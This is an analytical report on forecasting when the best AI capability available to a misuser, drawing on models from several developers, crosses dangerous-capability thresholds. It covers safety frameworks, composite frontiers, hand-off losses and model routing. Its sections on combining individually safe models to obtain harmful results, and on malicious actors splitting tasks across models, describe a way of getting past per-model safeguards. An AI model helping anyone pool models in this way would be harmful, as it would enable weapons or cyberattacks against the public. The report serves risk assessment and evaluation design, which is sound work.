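# Forecasting the Best AI Capability Available Across All Accessible Models

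## What a capability forecast measures and whose models it follows

A capability forecast estimates when AI models will reach a stated level of ability. In AI safety, the levels of most interest are those at which a model would help someone do serious harm, for example by guiding the production of a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. People who intend such harm have no reason to stay with one company's models. They can use the best model they can access and afford, or combine several by using different models for different parts of the job. Most forecasts of when AI will pass a danger level nevertheless follow one developer's successive models, so they can correctly predict when that developer will reach the level and still be wrong about when that ability becomes available to a misuser.

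### From test scores to a crossing date

Forecasters work from test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare models. Developers add their own tests for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the term "frontier capability assessment" for a procedure for determining whether a model has capabilities that could raise the risk of severe harm. Most of these assessments concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, or automated AI research.

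A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model would materially help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets several in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A more demanding one covers AI that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. Without such AI, a well-funded team would have to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds of people.

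Nobody can test that directly, so evaluators use stand-ins. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how evaluators write a suite of tasks that represent the abilities a misuser would need, try to get a high score out of the model, and match each threshold to a particular score. The crossing date is when a series of scores first reaches the score matched to the threshold.

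Scores often correspond only loosely to thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve companies' safety policies, found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". That same month, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. A threshold crossing may therefore span months, during which evaluators gradually become unable to rule it out.

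Some series use a scale other than a percentage score. One common scale is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, computes it by fitting a logistic (S-shaped) curve to a model's success rate against the time each task takes a human expert, then finding the task length at which the curve passes 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Another common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of model ability that the research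 group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

Whatever the scale, a forecaster has to decide whose scores go into the series. A developer series lists one developer's successive models with their scores and release dates. A wider series may mix closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer can limit misuse on its own service by refusing requests and banning customers, but it loses that control once other people have the parameters on their machines. Open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones. The lag is the time between when a closed model first reaches a score and when an open-weight model matches it.

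### Why forecasts follow one developer

The main reason is that companies write frontier safety frameworks for their own models. These frameworks are policies for recognising and containing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes their "if-then" structure, in which a company whose model crosses a threshold for enabling severe harm must judge whether its safeguards are good enough for it to deploy the model or train it further. A company applies the rule to its own models because those are the ones it can hold back. The laws that grew out of the frameworks also focus on a company's own conduct. California's SB-53, as Stelling and colleagues point out, sets fines of up to $1 million for a company that violates its own framework.

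The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI extends the same logic to forecasts. Its section on the most advanced models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to divide each major risk into tiers defined by measurable model capabilities. Each company must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it still concerns the company's own models. METR's (2025) template for company safety frameworks includes a standard section, "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", for a single company to fill in.

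Two provisions of the code refer to models other than the signatory's own. One lists market analysis of other models' capabilities as one way to gather background information. The other exempts a model from the code's security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one. The drafters evidently saw that protecting a model from theft achieves little when a better one is freely available, but they did not apply this reasoning to the timeline estimates.

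Testing also focuses on individual companies' models. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, so their evaluators ask whether that model has crossed the threshold. A company can also test its own unreleased model with the safeguards off, which it cannot do with a rival's. Public statements about thresholds therefore cover one company's models at a time. In June 2025, OpenAI announced extra precautions as its models approached its "High" threshold for biology. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The evidence did not show how close any other laboratory had come.

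Scores from one company are also the easiest to compare, because the company can keep the tasks, tools and scoring the same from model to model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) includes "relative" assessments among the common types. These compare a new model with ones that evaluators have already tested. Even the thresholds differ between companies, since Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its own capability levels, as do the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic.

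An outside evaluator can test different developers' models under the same conditions, but this takes work. For each model, METR chooses and adjusts the software that lets the model use tools, launches about 1,000 runs, and has people check the suspicious ones for cheating. For an open-weight model, it must first find a hosting company that runs the model correctly. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some releases. In May 2026, its list of recent models without a measurement included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Such gaps can make a capability threshold appear to have been crossed later than it was.

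Some capability series cover models from several developers. METR's includes American and Chinese models, both open and closed. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots the results as running maximums, which are step lines showing the highest score any tested model had reached by each date. The institute cautions that the report is not a forecast. To make a forecast from these lines, someone still has to choose a threshold, decide which models count and extend the line.

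The companies know that other developers' models matter. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly on the ground that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has since begun to rewrite the framework containing that provision, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Both passages deal with how a company should respond to its rivals, but neither calls for an estimate of when a rival's model will cross a threshold.

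### Four quantities, four dates

"The best AI available" can refer to any of four quantities, and writers on the subject often slide from one to another.

The top of a developer series is that developer's best model, which outsiders may not be able to use. Anthropic's periodic risk reports, for instance, cover all its publicly deployed models and some that only its own staff can run.

An ecosystem frontier is the highest score that any single model in a stated set has reached by a given date. One example is the score of the best publicly available model, which is the highest scorer among all models on general sale or free to download, whoever made them.

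An ecosystem frontier can also be defined for a single actor, as the best model in that actor's accessible set, meaning the models that the person or group can use at that date. Identity checks, national restrictions, price and lack of skill shrink this set, while stealing a model's parameters can expand it beyond what the public can use. A lone novice and a state may therefore have different frontiers. Where money is the main constraint, the relevant measure is the cost-limited frontier, the best performance obtainable within a stated budget.

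The composite frontier is the performance an actor can reach by choosing the best model in a set for each subtask. It can exceed the score of every single model because models have jagged capability profiles, meaning each is strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average, while choosing the ideal model for every question would have averaged 88.8%. The 88.8% figure assumes oracle selection, in which the chooser knows perfectly which model is most likely to succeed on each item. It is an upper bound on what a real user could get by choosing a model before seeing the answers.

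Three invented models are enough to show how the four quantities differ. Suppose a harmful project has two equally weighted subtasks, and the capability threshold is an average score of 70. Alder 1 and Alder 2 come from developer A, and Birch is an open-weight model from developer B.

| Model | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Average | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 80 | 50 | 65 | Anyone, from January |
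| Birch | 50 | 80 | 65 | Anyone, from March |
| Alder 2 | 75 | 75 | 75 | Developer A's staff from June; customers who pass an identity check from September; anyone from December |

For an actor who cannot pass the identity check, the composite frontier crosses the threshold in March, because Alder 1 on the first subtask and Birch on the second give an average of 80. Developer A's best model crosses it in June, when the company's evaluators test Alder 2. The best publicly available model crosses it in September, and the best single model that the actor can reach crosses it in December.

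A forecaster who follows developer A and correctly predicts a June crossing is three months late for an actor who combines models and six months early for one who does not. No test of a single model would have detected the crossing in March, because Alder 1 and Birch are each below the threshold. Suppose Alder 2 came from a third company, with the same scores and dates. The actor's composite, public and single-model dates would not change, but the forecaster who follows developer A would see its score stay at 65 and never cross the threshold.

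The March date assumes that the project can be split so that one model can pick up where another stopped, and that the actor knows which model suits which part. If either assumption fails, the usable composite is lower than 80, and the crossing may come later.

### Between capability and harm

Misusers don't all have access to the same models, so the best capability available to them varies. In the example, an actor who passes the identity check gets Alder 2 three months before one who does not. A forecast of misuse therefore has to specify the actor as well as the threshold.

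A model above the threshold also does not produce harm by itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the path to a harmful outcome to a ladder. AI supplies some of the rungs, and the actor still has to find the missing capabilities or resources elsewhere. By the paper's standard, an evaluation should show what risk a model adds beyond the tools the actor already has.

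*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk from cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. In seven of its nine scenarios, the best AI of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. AI contributed to the risk through all four factors, and no single factor dominated across the scenarios. The method is new, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

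## Why picking the best model for each subtask brings the date forward

In the example of Alder and Birch, two models that were each below the threshold crossed it together. The same can happen with a project that needs every part to succeed, because a second developer's model may already handle the part that the first developer's model cannot yet do.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that, across several kinds of misuse, combinations of models produced harmful results at much higher rates than either model did alone, even when each model looked safe by itself. A model can contribute to such a result without producing a harmful output. They concluded that testing models one at a time is inadequate, and that red-teaming (deliberately trying to misuse a system to test it) should go beyond single models. The paper first appeared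 in June 2024, so its measured rates are a poor guide to present systems, but its argument does not depend on the particular models tested.

Some misusers already use different models for different subtasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people the company banned increasingly appeared to be using several AI models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. A group of Chinese-language accounts got help from ChatGPT with phishing and malware, then asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI found no sign that its own models had given these actors new offensive abilities, and the cases are not evidence that any combination of models has crossed a capability threshold.

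### Comparing the two dates

Suppose a project has several essential subtasks. A model passes a subtask when it can do it well enough for the project to continue. Let t(i,j) be the date when developer i's series first passes subtask j, counting each model from the day the actor can use it. If a developer's series never passes a subtask, the date is infinitely late.

An actor who uses only developer i's models has to wait for that developer's slowest subtask:

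T(i) = max over j of t(i,j)

An actor who can use every developer's models needs only one of them to pass each subtask. The date for this pool is set by the subtask that is last to fall to anyone:

P = max over j of [ min over i of t(i,j) ]

P is never later than the earliest T(i). To see why, pick any developer k and any subtask j. The first date on which anyone passes j cannot be later than the date on which k passes it, and that date cannot be later than T(k), when k passes its slowest subtask:

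min over i of t(i,j) ≤ t(k,j) ≤ T(k)

This holds for every subtask, including the last one solved, so P ≤ T(k). It also holds for every developer, so P is no later than the fastest developer's date.

The two dates are equal when some developer has passed every subtask by the time each one has been passed by at least one developer. That developer must be first, or tied for first, to pass the last subtask, but it can have come second or third on the others. Being first on the last subtask is not enough, because the developer may still fail another one that a rival passed earlier.

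Adding a developer to the pool can make P earlier or leave it unchanged, but cannot delay it. Splitting a subtask into smaller pieces has the same effect if moving work between models adds no overhead, because different developers may be first on different pieces. But if no model can do one of the pieces, pooling does not help with it, and the actor must do it some other way.

A small example has two developers, X and Y, and three subtasks.

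| Subtask | X passes | Y passes | First pass by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | August | January |
| B | September | March | March |
| C | June | October | June |
| Whole project | September | October | June |

X's models can do the whole project in September and Y's in October. Together they can do it in June, with X's models doing subtasks A and C and Y's doing B. A forecaster who follows only X and predicts its date correctly is three months late. A forecaster who follows both developers but waits for a single model that can do everything is also three months late. If X had passed B in May, its models could have done the whole project alone in June, and using Y's as well would not have made the date any earlier.

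### When success is a matter of probability

Models seldom go from always failing a subtask to always passing it. A more realistic version gives each model a probability of success on each part. Here are X and Y at some fixed date, with new numbers:

| | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.162 |
| Y alone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Better model for each | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.432 |

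The last column is the product of the three probabilities. Each developer's models complete about one project in six, while the combination completes more than two in five.

Moving work between models can lose something. The second model may misread what the first one did, or lack information that the first one had. Let h be the fraction of the success probability that survives each hand-off. The combination runs from X to Y and back to X, so it has two hand-offs and succeeds with probability 0.432 × h². It beats X alone when

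0.432 × h² > 0.162, or h > √0.375 ≈ 0.61

Combining the models is therefore worthwhile as long as each hand-off reduces the chance of success by less than 39%. The actor could also hand over only once, using X for A and Y for B and C. That succeeds with probability 0.36 × h, which beats X alone when h is above 0.45. Switching back to X for C is worth the second hand-off only when h is above about 0.83, because X is only slightly better than Y at C.

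A combination of models can beat the best single developer and still fall short of a threshold. If the threshold were a one-in-three chance of completing the project, the combination would need h to be above about 0.88. Losses in the hand-off can therefore delay the date when the pool crosses the threshold, even when combining is still the better choice. But the pool will cross no later than the best single developer, as long as the actor recognises when to stay with one model.

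These calculations assume independence, meaning that a model's chance of succeeding on one part doesn't depend on how the other parts went. That is doubtful, because some projects are easier than others in every part. At the opposite extreme, a model that succeeds on its hardest part of a project always succeeds on the easier ones. X alone would then complete 0.3 of projects, which is its success rate on B, and Y alone would complete 0.4, its success rate on A. The result for the combination would depend on whether the same projects are easy for both models.

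| How successes are related | Best developer alone | Combination, before losses | h needed with two hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.162 | 0.432 | 0.61 |
| Same projects easy for both models | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Linked within each model, unrelated between them | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Before losses, combining models still does better in every row, but by much less. The advantage is largest in the independent case, so a forecaster who just multiplies benchmark scores will tend to overstate how much combining helps.

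### Dividing the work and choosing the models

Some work is easy to divide among models because each part produces something another model can use, such as a document or a program. Influence operations are often divided this way, with text from one tool and video from another. OpenAI also described a set of Korean-language accounts, each of which seemed to be used for one technical job. Other work depends on understanding that builds up along the way and is never written down, and there is less evidence about how well such work can be divided. When Fowler and colleagues tested models on long tasks involving tools, they used one model for each whole run, because the best model might change at every step and finding the ideal sequence was too hard to compute. They may therefore have underestimated the gains from pooling models on such tasks.

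A project may also include steps that no language model performs. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the hard steps in making a biological weapon were physical ones, such as getting materials and working safely in a laboratory. Models may give better advice on those steps now, but someone still has to carry them out. The inequality applies only to the part of a project that AI performs.

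The actor also has to know which model suits which subtask. People and programs do badly when they have to choose a model for each question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, because the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong answer.

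Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested several routers, which are programs that send each question to the model they expect to do best. On a pool of 15 models, one router scored 90.6%, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Two others did worse than the best single model. When a language model acted as the router, using a summary of each model's strengths, it sent every question to the same model. Chen attributes these results to how little a question's wording reveals about which model will be right when the leading models disagree.

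A misuser who divides a project into a few large parts can choose models more easily, because published tests already show each model's broad strengths. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares leading models of July and August 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of changes to large software projects, against 64.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Sol led the best model from any other company by 12.2 points. On 14 benchmarks, picking the better of these two models gave the same result as picking the best of six. These choices were made with the scores already known, but anyone could have read the main differences from public tables.

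Public tests rarely cover the dangerous subtasks themselves, so an actor has to guess which model is best at each one from results on similar harmless tasks. When a subtask's result can be tested immediately, as with a program that either runs or does not, the actor can partly make up for not knowing by trying several models and keeping what works. Trial and error is slow and expensive when mistakes show up only at the end of the project.

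### What hand-offs lose

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a study of 58,000 runs, tested switching between a weaker and a stronger model partway through coding tasks, using one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models. When the stronger model took over from the weaker one with the full record of the work so far, the Claude pair succeeded on 69.2% of tasks, against 79.2% for the stronger model alone. The GPT pair succeeded on 67.5%, against 83.7%. Dividing each pair's success rate by the stronger model's own rate gives a rough h of 0.87 for Claude and 0.81 for GPT.

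The loss depended on what the second model received. When the stronger model got the edited files but not the record of how the weaker model had produced them, the ratios rose to 0.91 and 0.95. A strong model seems to do better without seeing a weak model's wrong turns. When the stronger model went first, the record helped. The weaker GPT model finished 81.0% of tasks with it and 75.4% without it, which suggests that a weak model benefits from seeing a strong one's reasoning.

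All these ratios are above the 0.61 needed in the independent case, but the lowest is just short of 0.82 and several are below 0.91. They are only stand-ins for h. They understate h for a misuser who gives each model a complete part that it does well, because the switches came at arbitrary points in a task and some of the shortfall came from the weaker model's bad work rather than the hand-off. But each pair came from a single developer, and models from different developers might work less well from each other's output.

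Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested switching between models across developers in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. For every pairing of nine models, one model wrote the early turns of a conversation and the other wrote only the last. On a test of following accumulated instructions, switching changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points compared with the second model writing every turn. About three-quarters of the pairings showed no statistically significant change. On a test of answering questions about a passage, the largest loss and the largest gain correspond to an h of about 0.94 and 1.06. An h above 1 means the second model did better when continuing the other model's work than when continuing its own. These were short conversations, though, and much more can go wrong in a project lasting days.

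Small losses at each hand-off also multiply. With h at 0.9, the chance of success falls to 81% of its original value after two hand-offs and 35% after ten. An actor who keeps splitting a project into smaller pieces will eventually lose more from hand-offs than they gain from choosing a better model for each piece.

### When models share the same weaknesses

Pooling brings the date forward only if developers are slow on different subtasks. If every developer's models struggle with the same subtask, the full task can't be completed until one developer solves it, and that developer's models may well be able to do all the other subtasks already.

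Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. This makes voting among models less useful, but it does not show how often every model in the pool fails, and one correct model is enough if the actor can identify it.

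Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of questions in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 questions, but it is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On graduate-level science questions that required a written answer, all the models failed on the same 12.7%. A forecaster who estimates the pool's failures from pairs of models will set the pool's crossing date too early.

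Shared failure may matter less on hard subtasks than on easy ones. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), four models answered questions with different limits on how much they could reason. As the limit rose, the models came to solve the same items on easier tests but continued to solve different ones on a harder test. Hard subtasks decide the crossing date, and models are more likely to keep solving different items on those.

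### If one general model leads everywhere

Pooling models would not bring the date forward if the leading developer were ahead on every subtask, and there is a good case that AI is moving in this direction. Companies now build general models, and a model that improves on one test usually improves on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single statistical component accounted for about half the variation in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75%, across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs that tested different kinds of skill. Kaliaperumal's figures also give this view some support, since the best single model averaged 97.6% of the top score across the 14 benchmarks.

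The condition for equality also supports this view. The leader only has to be good enough at every subtask by the time any model first passes the last one. It doesn't need the highest score on each, so a general model that comes a close second on a few could easily meet the condition. The gain can also be small without one dominant company. If all the leading developers passed each subtask within weeks of one another, picking the best model for each would bring the date forward by weeks at most.

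But correlations across many models are weak evidence about the few at the top. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Two developers could trade the lead from subtask to subtask and the correlation would still be high. An average is also weak evidence, since a developer's date depends on its worst subtask. Kaliaperumal's 14 benchmarks came from OpenAI's launch table, which may have favoured OpenAI's model, and the comparison left out Claude Opus 5. That model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, where the previous record was 7.8%.

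Epoch AI's analysis also found a smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance. Claude models stood out on it because they were relatively good at using tools and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, which could reflect what Anthropic chose to work on. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so whoever has the most of it leads on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them. Different spending would then produce different strengths, although a developer with enough money could still lead on everything. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

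Even if one model leads on every subtask, misusers may be using other models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving its more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models was one of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's outputs to train another. Fable was available for only the last part of that period, and Anthropic can report only what it detects. Still, when an actor cannot use the leading model, pooling the remaining models makes a difference unless one of them leads on every subtask.

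Evaluators could settle the question by giving every developer's successive models the same subtasks, with the same tools and scoring, and recording when each first passes. If one general model leads, P and the earliest T(i) will coincide for one threshold after another. A gap that stays at several months would be evidence against a single leader. Evaluators would need to repeat any test with a result close to the pass mark, because P uses the earliest of several uncertain dates and will tend to select lucky scores. Epoch AI also suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models have not been trained on still follow general capability. If they do, the developer that leads on familiar tests is more likely to lead on dangerous subtasks that no public benchmark covers.

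## How much better a pool of models is than its best member

Choosing the best model for each subtask can make the crossing date earlier but never later. The size of the gain depends on how much the models differ. Researchers measure the pool's advantage by giving many models the same questions and comparing the best single model's results with those from choosing the best model for each question. The pool does better on almost every test, but part of its lead is a statistical artifact, and much of the rest is unavailable to someone who has to choose a model before seeing its answer.

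### Jagged profiles in practice

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 21 datasets and found that none led in every subject. Among 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters, Intern-S1-mini or Qwen3-8B often led in mathematics, Qwen-Coder or Fin-R1 in programming, and other models in logic. Large general models may perform more evenly across subjects, because some of the small models are specialised, such as Qwen-Coder for programming.

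A pool of models can complete tasks that its best member fails, even when that member is clearly ahead. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), ten models each attempted the same 157 robot planning tasks. OpenAI's Astra did best, completing 126. The other nine models completed 16 of the 31 tasks that Astra failed, which brings the pool's total to 142. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 11 of those 16, Claude Fable added three more, and the remaining seven models added two between them.

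The ranking can also change with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write before it has to answer. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, Llama 3.3 70B led on grade-school mathematics at a limit of 256 tokens, with 62.4% against 48.6% for GPT-OSS 20B. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led with 94.9%. On graduate-level science questions, the smallest of the four models led at 512 tokens, and two larger models were nearly tied for first at 4,096. Part of the change occurs because some models write at length and run out of tokens before they answer. Still, a table of the best model for each task holds only for a stated token limit, and an actor with a small budget may have a different best model from one with a large budget.

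### What perfect choice would be worth

Oracle selection sets the ceiling for anyone who must pick one model per item in advance. Write p(n,l) for the probability that model l succeeds on item n. With N items,

oracle score = (1/N) × sum over n of [ max over l of p(n,l) ]

best single model = max over l of [ (1/N) × sum over n of p(n,l) ]

The oracle uses the best model for each item, while the ordinary comparison picks the single model with the highest average across all items. In the earlier example with success probabilities on three subtasks, X averages 0.60, Y averages 0.57, and the oracle would average 0.77.

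Fowler and colleagues estimated oracle scores by running each of 21 models ten times on every item of 16 benchmarks. They report that oracle selection cuts the error rate by an average of 54% compared with the best single model on each benchmark. All eleven authors list an affiliation with Martian, which sells model routing, so they have a commercial interest in the gain being large.

| Benchmark | Best single model (%) | Oracle selection (%) | Perfect judge, one try per model (%) | Perfect judge, ten tries per model (%) |
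|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.8 | 49.0 | 57.4 | 74.2 |
| BigCodeBench | 35.8 | 49.1 | 66.7 | 77.5 |
| MedCalcBench | 70.5 | 86.4 | 90.8 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average of all 16 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 95.2 |

The 54% is the average of each benchmark's percentage cut in errors, so a benchmark with almost no errors left counts as much as a hard one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a rise in score from 98.8% to 99.5% counts as a 57% cut. The average error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. The cut is 14% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which models carry out long tasks through a computer's command line. That benchmark is among the closest of the 16 to the technical projects a misuse forecaster cares about.

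Much of the benefit comes from knowing which model suits which kind of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model across all the benchmarks, averaged 69%, while using the best model for each benchmark averaged 82.4%. If both averages weight the benchmarks equally, choosing one model per benchmark achieves about two-thirds of the gain from 69% to the oracle score.

A project with more varied subtasks should therefore gain more from a pool. Fowler and colleagues simulated ten models with different aptitudes for 30 topics. Oracle selection gained little when nearly all items came from one topic, and most when they covered the topics evenly. This result follows from how they built the simulated models, so it is not evidence of how much real models' aptitudes vary.

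The last two columns of the table show what would happen if every model tried every item, instead of one chosen in advance, and someone could always recognise a correct answer without effort. Compared with a single attempt by the best model, one try per model cuts errors by 66% on average, and ten tries per model cut them by 82%. But ten tries from each of 21 models makes 210 attempts per question, and letting the best model try 210 times would probably produce some of the same gain. The 82% figure does not separate the effect of using more models from the effect of making more attempts.

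### The optimizer's curse

Nobody can observe p(n,l) directly, so researchers run each model a few times on an item and estimate p(n,l) from the share of runs that succeed. They then credit the oracle with the highest estimate. This bias, called the optimizer's curse, overstates the oracle's performance because the model with the highest estimate is often one that got lucky.

Suppose all the models are equally good at an item and their scores follow a normal distribution. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by roughly

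σ × √(2 log L / G)

Here L is the number of models, G is the number of runs of each model, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the standard deviation of the score on a single run. The bias grows slowly as models are added, and it halves when each model is run four times as often.

For example, if 21 models each succeed on an item half the time, σ is 0.5. With ten runs each, the formula gives a bias of 0.39 and an apparent best score of 0.89. The formula overshoots with so few runs, and an exact calculation gives a score of 0.79. Even so, the oracle appears to gain 0.29 by choosing among models that are equally likely to succeed.

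Fowler and colleagues corrected for the bias in two ways. First, they calculated the oracle score with different numbers of runs and extrapolated its decline to an unlimited number. In their simulations, the bias followed a simple power law only from about 50 runs, so with ten they had to fit a more flexible curve, which makes the extrapolation riskier. Second, they used a statistical model in which each item has a topic and a difficulty, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. It estimates success probabilities from all the results together, so one lucky run on one item counts for less. They checked both methods on simulated data where the true answer was known.

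The measured bias was small. Uncorrected oracle scores were 1.2% too high on average, and the correction lowered the mean score from 89.4% to 88.8%. Models mostly pass or fail a given item consistently, so luck rarely changes the result. The bias was larger on BigCodeBench, a hard programming test, where the correction lowered the score from 53.6% to 49.1% and removed a quarter of the oracle's apparent lead over the best single model.

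When the models are nearly identical, most of a pool's measured lead over its best member can be due to chance. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained five copies of one model, changing only the random seed, and had each answer 240 geometry problems 16 times. They counted a problem as covered if a copy's success rate on it was at least 10%. Choosing the best copy for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy did. When they shuffled the results among the copies, the gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they chose copies using half the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap shrank to 2.0 points. Leading models from different companies differ far more than these copies, but the split-half check is easy to apply to any pool with repeated runs.

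Single runs are a poor basis for choosing between models. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026), the model that looked best changed from one run to another on 97% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 64.5% of a set of competition mathematics problems.

Using one run per model also changes what the oracle measures. It counts an item as a success if any model got it right, which is equivalent to trying every model and keeping the correct answer. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) illustrates the difference with ten models that each have a 10% chance of success. Trying them all gives a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, if their successes are independent, while picking one still gives 10%. In real data from 11 open-weight models with 30 answers per question, the difference was smaller: 0.4 points on grade-school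 mathematics, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science. Only someone who can recognise a correct answer can reach the higher score.

How researchers mark answers can matter more than either effect. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) compared marking by an AI judge with checking for an exact match to the right answer. The results differed by 13 points on a general-knowledge test and by 10.3 points on medical questions.

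### How much a real chooser captures

Larger studies confirm that routers, which pick a model for each question, capture little of the gap. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 selection methods on five benchmarks, and the best versions fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the oracle. The designs varied widely, but the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past questions and uses whichever model did well on them, was among the leaders on every benchmark.

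Noise explains little of this shortfall. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with the majority result of ten on one benchmark, about 93% of the gap remained. A lack of training was not the main problem either. With 13 times as many training questions, a larger network for processing them and further tuning, eight methods improved by 1.24 points on average and remained about 13 points below the oracle.

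The methods had mostly learned which models are strong in general. They did much worse on questions that only a few models could answer, and this caused 53% to 81% of the gap. Li and colleagues found the same weakness. When at most three of 20 small models answered correctly, two leading methods picked one of the correct models less than a quarter of the time. In tests on large models, a commercial service from OpenRouter did not beat the best single model.

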